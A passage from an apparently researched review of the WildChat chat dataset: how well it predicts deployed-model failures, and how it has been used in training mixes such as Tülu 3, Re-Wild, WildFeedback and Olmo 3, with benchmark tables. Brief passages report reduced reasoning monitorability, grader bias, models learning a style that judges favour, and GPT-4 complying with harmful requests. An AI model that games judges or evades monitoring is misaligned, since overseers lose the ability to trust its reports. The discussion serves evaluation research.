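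The models' release dates could also explain some of the agreement between WildChat and Petri. Leike describes large improvements at Anthropic during 2025, and improvements at OpenAI and Google around the same time. If newer models are better in most respects, almost any reasonable test will rank them above older ones. Comparing models released within a few weeks of each other would show whether the two still agree without this trend.

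The comparison doesn't show that WildChat predicts how other companies' models fail in real use, because Petri's scenarios are synthetic and the study had no production data from Anthropic, Google or anyone else.

### How far to trust the production rates

The "true" rates in OpenAI's study come from a filtered sample of ChatGPT conversations. Williams and colleagues used conversations only from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and they excluded temporary chats, business accounts, the API, Codex and anything with an attached file. People who keep sensitive conversations out of OpenAI's training data are missing from this sample, much as people unwilling to have their conversations published are missing from WildChat. Agreement between the two samples is weak evidence of how models behave in the conversations that both leave out.

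All five models in this comparison are OpenAI's, as were the models that wrote WildChat's original replies. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear whether this makes WildChat better at predicting how OpenAI's models fail than how other companies' models fail.

An OpenAI model also did the grading. Missed cases need not distort the comparison with production traffic. If the grader misses half of all cases in both samples, the ratio between the two rates stays the same. False alarms are a bigger problem because the failures are so rare. A grader that wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000 would add 10 cases per 100,000 to both rates, as much as the real rate of some failures, and make the two rates look more alike than they are. OpenAI had validated its graders before, but Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the graders may be imperfect.

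In the comparison between companies, the grader could favour models trained under the same policies as itself, a risk Sheahan and Carroll note. They repeated the grading with o3 and got almost the same order (a rank correlation of 0.971), but o3 is also an OpenAI model, so a judge from another company would be a better check.

Outside researchers also usually can't see a model's private reasoning. When Sheahan and Carroll hid this reasoning from the grader, the average error on misalignment rose only from 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. Reasoning may also become less informative for the companies that can see it. OpenAI writes in its safety report on GPT-6 Astra that the model's "monitorability has decreased" compared with GPT-5.6 Sol.

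*How we measure alignment* (December 3, 2026) lists deployment simulation among OpenAI's current methods. No other laboratory appears to have repeated the WildChat comparison on its own traffic, although Williams and colleagues encouraged others to do so. Outsiders can rerun the WildChat half of the experiment on any model they can access, but they can't check the results against the model's real traffic.

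## What happens when models are trained on WildChat

Training prompts can be useful even if they don't resemble typical use. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 7B on WildChat conversations from before mid-July 2023 to make WildLlama. On MT-bench, a set of 80 two-part questions that GPT-4 grades out of ten, WildLlama scored 6.35. Vicuna, a model of the same size trained with the same settings on other people's ChatGPT conversations, scored 6.13, and GPT-3.5 scored 7.94. This comparison is now mainly of historical interest because later training sets combine WildChat with many other sources.

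### Tülu 3 and the choice of WildChat over ShareGPT

In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) describe an open post-training recipe from the Allen Institute, which had helped build WildChat. They rejected ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online, because those people had never agreed to its release or its use in training. They also dropped parts of other datasets that contained ShareGPT material.

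WildChat's visitors had agreed to publication and the dataset came with a clear licence, which together give a much stronger basis for reuse. However, the WildChat paper's summary of the agreement doesn't specifically mention training other models. It lists research, service improvement and product development as uses of the data.

The Tülu 3 team took the GPT-4 conversations from the full version of WildChat-1M. They removed the 5.4% that overlapped with their safety tests, so the model wouldn't be tested on prompts it had already seen. They used 100,000 of the 241,307 available prompts for supervised fine-tuning, about 11% of the 939,344 examples in that stage. They also list 100,000 for preference tuning.

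For SFT, the team kept GPT-4's original answers to the WildChat prompts, but for preference tuning they kept only the prompts. Four models, drawn at random from a larger pool, answered each prompt, and GPT-4o rated the answers for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and how well they followed instructions. The highest-rated answer became the preferred one and a lower-rated answer the rejected one.

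Most of the 100,000 preference prompts went only into the mix for the 70-billion-parameter model. The sets labelled as WildChat make up a third of the pairs in that mix and about 10% in the mix for the 8-billion-parameter (8B) model. Lambert and colleagues report that WildChat prompts generally helped at this stage too, but the 8B mixes they list all averaged between 60.5 and 62.3 on their benchmarks, so the choice of prompts made little difference.

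### Removing WildChat from the mix

To measure WildChat's contribution to SFT, Lambert and colleagues retrained the 8B model without it. They did the same for other parts of the mix, including the maths data.

| Benchmark | Full mix | Without WildChat | Without maths data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 scores | 60.1 | 58.9 | 58.2 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (open-ended requests, judged by a model) | 12.4 | 7.5 | 12.0 |
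| IFEval (instructions a program can check, such as "exactly 3 paragraphs") | 72.8 | 70.1 | 70.6 |
| Safety | 93.1 | 95.2 | 93.5 |

The drop in the average is probably real, because when the team trained the full mix five times with different random seeds, the average varied only from 59.8 to 60.1. They reported the best of those runs, so the fairest estimate of the drop is about one point rather than 1.2. About a third of the net drop comes from AlpacaEval. The comparison would be harder to interpret for the 70B model, whose average ranged from 70.0 to 72.6 over just three seeds.

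The team didn't replace the missing examples, so the model without WildChat also had 11% less training data. Lambert and colleagues found that more SFT data generally improved the average score, so some of the loss could come simply from having less data. The smaller dataset is unlikely to explain the AlpacaEval result, because removing the maths data, which is more than three times the size of WildChat's share, barely changed that score. Removing the maths data lowered the IFEval score by nearly the same amount as removing WildChat, so that fall is less specific to WildChat.

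Even the AlpacaEval result doesn't show that the model needed WildChat in particular. WildChat supplied about 86% of the examples in Tülu 3's "general" category, so dropping it removed most of the ordinary chat. Another source of varied questions with good answers might have worked just as well. Lambert and colleagues present the result as evidence for "diverse real-world data", but they didn't test replacing WildChat with the same number of synthetic chats.

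The safety score rose by 2.1 points when WildChat was removed from the training data, and nobody isolated the cause. GPT-4 may have complied with some harmful requests in the full version of WildChat, and the new model may have learned to do the same. Removing WildChat also makes the dedicated safety examples a larger share of the remaining data, but removing the maths data increases their share more and raised the score by only 0.4 points. Training on the standard version, which excludes the flagged conversations, would be an easy test of the first explanation.

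### Keeping the prompts and replacing the answers

In *WILDCHAT-50M*, Feuer and Hegde (2025) kept WildChat's user messages and had more than 50 open-weight models write new replies. They then built an SFT mix, Re-Wild, from 246,750 WildChat conversations with answers by Qwen2.5-72B, 99,800 multiple-choice knowledge questions and 20,000 algebra problems. Re-Wild is about 40% the size of Tülu 3's SFT mix, but Llama 3.1 8B did better on average over nine benchmarks when trained on Re-Wild than when trained on Tülu 3's mix. Its largest advantages were in chat and instruction following. The paper plots this comparison, and the exact scores are in its code repository.

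The two mixes differ in both prompts and answers, so the win doesn't show which mattered more. Feuer and Hegde also didn't test coding, which takes up a substantial part of Tülu 3's mix. Their more informative experiment trained the same base model on 250,000 WildChat conversations at a time, changing only the model that wrote the answers:

| Model that wrote the answers | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-bench | IFEval | MMLU-Pro (knowledge) |
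|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 41.0 | 6.86 | 37% | 30% |
| Jamba 1.5 Mini | 25.1 | 6.05 | 26% | 29% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 24.9 | 6.23 | 34% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.1 | 6.26 | 38% | 33% |
| Qwen2-7B | 17.3 | 6.03 | 29% | 30% |
| Command R+ | 13.4 | 6.05 | 28% | 32% |

With prompts from the same source, the AlpacaEval score varied threefold, while the knowledge score hardly changed. The size of the answering model didn't predict the AlpacaEval score well, since Command R+, the largest of the six, gave the lowest. Mixing answers from several models didn't help. When Feuer and Hegde increased the number of conversations from 100,000 to 500,000, the gains levelled off quickly with WildChat's original GPT answers but continued with the three other answer sources they tried. Much of WildChat's weakness as training data therefore came from the age of its answers, and generating new answers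 fixes that without needing new users.

Part of the gain may come from presentation. The trained models closely copied their teachers' use of headings, lists and bold text, and the judging model described answers based on Qwen's as comprehensive and clear. In some comparisons, a judge's preference reversed and it cited factual accuracy, which the trained models hadn't acquired along with the style. A high AlpacaEval score may partly mean that a model has learned to write in a style that judges rate highly.

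### Learning from users' reactions

About 41% of WildChat conversations continue after the first reply, and the user's next message often shows whether that reply was good. In *WildFeedback*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) turned such reactions into preference pairs. They used GPT-4 to search 148,715 multi-turn conversations for signs of satisfaction, such as thanks, and dissatisfaction, such as corrections. About 13% contained one or the other, and dissatisfaction was much more common.

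GPT-4 then summarised what the user seemed to want. In one version of the dataset, the reply that had annoyed the user became the rejected answer, and GPT-4 wrote a preferred answer guided by the summary. In the other version, the model being trained wrote both answers, and GPT-4 discarded pairs in which the supposedly better answer didn't fit the user's preference. The result was 20,281 examples. Some users wanted explicit or otherwise harmful content, so the team instructed the answering model to respond safely.

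Shi and colleagues trained three small models on WildFeedback, using SFT and then DPO. Trained on GPT-4's answers, Phi 3 improved from 24.3 to 34.9 on AlpacaEval. Most of that gain has little to do with user feedback, since training the same model on GPT-4's answers to prompts from UltraFeedback, a standard preference dataset, brought it to 32.5. Shi and colleagues write that WildFeedback consistently outperformed UltraFeedback, but their results include exceptions. With GPT-4's answers, for example, Qwen 2 scored 39.4 with WildFeedback and 40.6 with UltraFeedback. When the models were trained on answers they had written themselves, WildFeedback did better for all three, by 1.3 to 4.3 points.

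UltraFeedback's prompts also differ from WildChat's, so this comparison can't separate the value of the feedback from the value of the prompts. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, ran the control this comparison lacks. They trained two 7B models under several conditions, each using 20,000 WildChat conversations with new answers written by GPT-4o-mini. In one condition, GPT-4o-mini answered randomly chosen prompts from scratch. In another, it answered prompts that had led to a complaint and could see what the user had complained about.

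| Model and test | Before training | Random prompts, fresh answers | Complaints used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, MT-bench | 6.09 | 6.19 | 6.86 |
| Mistral, MT-bench | 3.09 | 5.96 | 6.32 |
| Vicuna, WildBench | 26.0 | 28.7 | 23.4 |
| Mistral, WildBench | −19.0 | 56.2 | 31.8 |

Using the complaints in training improved results on MT-bench, which has short questions, but worsened them on WildBench, whose questions are longer and come from the same source as WildChat. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench's requests are already clear, so a model trained to guess at unstated wishes may follow them less closely.

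The feedback is also hard to identify. Liu and colleagues labelled 34 multi-turn WildChat conversations by hand and found feedback in the second user message of 30 of them, far more than the 13% of conversations that Shi and colleagues report. Liu and colleagues counted rephrased questions and requests for more detail as negative feedback, which probably explains much of the gap. When GPT-4o-mini labelled the hand-annotated conversations from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, it found only 36% of the feedback, and 39% of what it marked as feedback was something else. Praise also tended to follow slightly more toxic prompts, because some users thanked the model for answering requests it should have refused.

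Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, avoid labelling feedback altogether. They show the model an old conversation together with the user's next message, and measure how much that message changes the probability of each token (a word or part of a word) in the reply:

advantage = log P(token | conversation, next message) − log P(token | conversation)

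Suppose a user asks for YES or NO, gets "YES, water is wet" and objects to the extra words. Given the objection, the model assigns the extra words a lower probability, so they have a negative advantage. Training then makes the model less likely to write them even without an objection. No stronger model writes new answers, so any improvement can't come from imitating one.

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four models on about 14,000 conversations from WildFeedback. AlpacaEval scores rose from 49.3 to 51.9 for Qwen3-8B and from 37.9 to 46.1 for Qwen3-4B, though the smaller model got slightly worse at hard maths and coding prompts. Two versions of Olmo 3, a newer Allen Institute model, gained 0.9 and 1.4 points. Users' reactions seem to contain something a model can learn from, but most of these gains are small.

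### How much WildChat newer models use

The Allen Institute's later training sets still contain WildChat. *Olmo 3* (2025) gives the amounts for the "Think" models, which write out their reasoning before answering. It also gives the amounts for the reinforcement-learning (RL) stage of the "Instruct" models, which answer directly. In RL, a model learns from the scores its own answers receive. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reuses the Instruct recipe and reprints the amounts for its SFT and DPO stages.

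| Training mix | WildChat examples | Share of the mix |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3, SFT | 100,000 | 11% |
| Re-Wild, SFT | 246,750 | 67% |
| Olmo 3 Think 7B, SFT | 83,054 | 4% |
| Olmo 3 Think, DPO | 40,701 | 20% |
| Olmo 3 Think, RL | 7,129 | 7% |
| Olmo 3 Instruct, SFT | 302,406 | about 14% |
| Olmo 3 Instruct, DPO | 30,248 | about 20% |
| Olmo 3 Instruct, RL | 18,761 | 11% |

The RL figures count only prompts drawn directly from WildChat-4.8M. Both RL mixes also reuse prompts from Tülu 3, some of which may come from WildChat. As recently as October 2026, *WildTrace* (2026), a study of detecting a model's training data, trained its models on the Instruct sets.

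For the Think models, the Olmo team kept the prompts and replaced the answers. For SFT, DeepSeek R1 wrote the reasoning and answers. For DPO, the preferred answer came from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and the rejected one from a Qwen model about a fiftieth the size.

The team also added up to 100,000 chats from WildChat and OpenAssistant, a set written by volunteers, to a small mix of 100,000 reasoning examples. This raised the average score from 39.2 to 44.2 and the AlpacaEval score from 19.0 to 38.5, but lowered a coding score from 35.4 to 28.7. Adding safety data instead also raised the AlpacaEval score, to 33.0. Much of the improvement therefore probably came from adding anything other than long reasoning problems. WildChat and OpenAssistant still gave the highest AlpacaEval score of the additions tested.

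### Whether the users' habits carry over

Nearly all of this evidence is benchmark scores. Tülu 3's twelve scores, for example, all come from tests in English. Training on WildChat could raise all twelve and still do little for the people the dataset underrepresents, such as Arabic speakers or people planning trips.

Liu and colleagues also trained the same models on LMSYS-Chat-1M, again with answers by GPT-4o-mini, which allows a limited test of whether training on WildChat helps most on questions from WildChat's users. With randomly chosen prompts, Mistral scored 56.2 on WildBench after training on WildChat and 49.0 after training on LMSYS-Chat-1M. On MT-bench, whose questions cover common types of request in LMSYS-Chat-1M, the two scores were nearly equal, at 5.96 and 6.02. Mistral therefore did better with WildChat only on WildBench, whose questions come from WildChat's users. Vicuna's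 two WildBench scores were nearly equal, at 28.7 and 28.9. The datasets also differ in prompt length and quality, so even Mistral's result may not be due to who the users were.

Zhao and colleagues found some evidence that WildChat's prompts are broad. They trained a model on the opening prompts of each of several datasets, then measured how well it predicted the prompts in the others. The model trained on WildChat predicted the prompts in ShareGPT and OpenAssistant better than every other model except the one trained on the dataset being tested. However, many of the people behind those datasets were early chatbot users, like WildChat's. On MT-bench, WildLlama did especially well at role-play and coding, which fits what WildChat's users asked for, but the benchmark has only about ten questions per category.

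Developers remove some of the skew by hand. The Olmo 3 team filtered out or reduced image requests and simple greetings, and judged from informal tests that this improved the model's behavior. While preparing their RL data, they found that the most frequent fictional characters in a sample of 57,819 prompts were Natsuki, Monika, Sayori and Yuri, from *Doki Doki Literature Club*. Natsuki alone appeared 1,284 times. Other researchers had traced the prompts about these characters to one prolific user. The team capped each character at ten examples.

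Other choices add to the skew. For the same RL data, the Olmo team used only WildChat's English prompts, discarding the Chinese and Russian conversations that make the dataset unusual. Shi and colleagues built their WildFeedback test from preferences that were similar to many others, to reflect the majority view. But this majority includes only WildChat users who complained, and WildChat's users already resemble heavy users of other chatbots. A model could do well on this test while ignoring what less typical users want.

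None of the experiments above varied which WildChat users a model learned from. To test this directly, researchers could train copies of the same model on prompts from different groups, such as Russian speakers, Americans or a sample with one conversation per IP address. Each group would supply the same number of prompts, and a single model would write all the training answers. Testing the trained copies on requests from people outside WildChat would show whether a group's habits had carried over, and whose requests were answered less well as a result.

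### Personal details in the training data

Replacing the answers doesn't remove what users wrote about themselves. *Trust No Bot* (2024) found personal details in WildChat that the automatic scrubbing had missed, and these can end up in any training set that reuses the prompts. Feuer and Hegde kept the user messages unchanged and warn that such details may remain in their dataset. The new replies in that dataset could also repeat a name or address from a prompt. If someone asks for their conversations to be removed from WildChat, that won't automatically remove the copies in derived datasets or anything a trained model has memorised.
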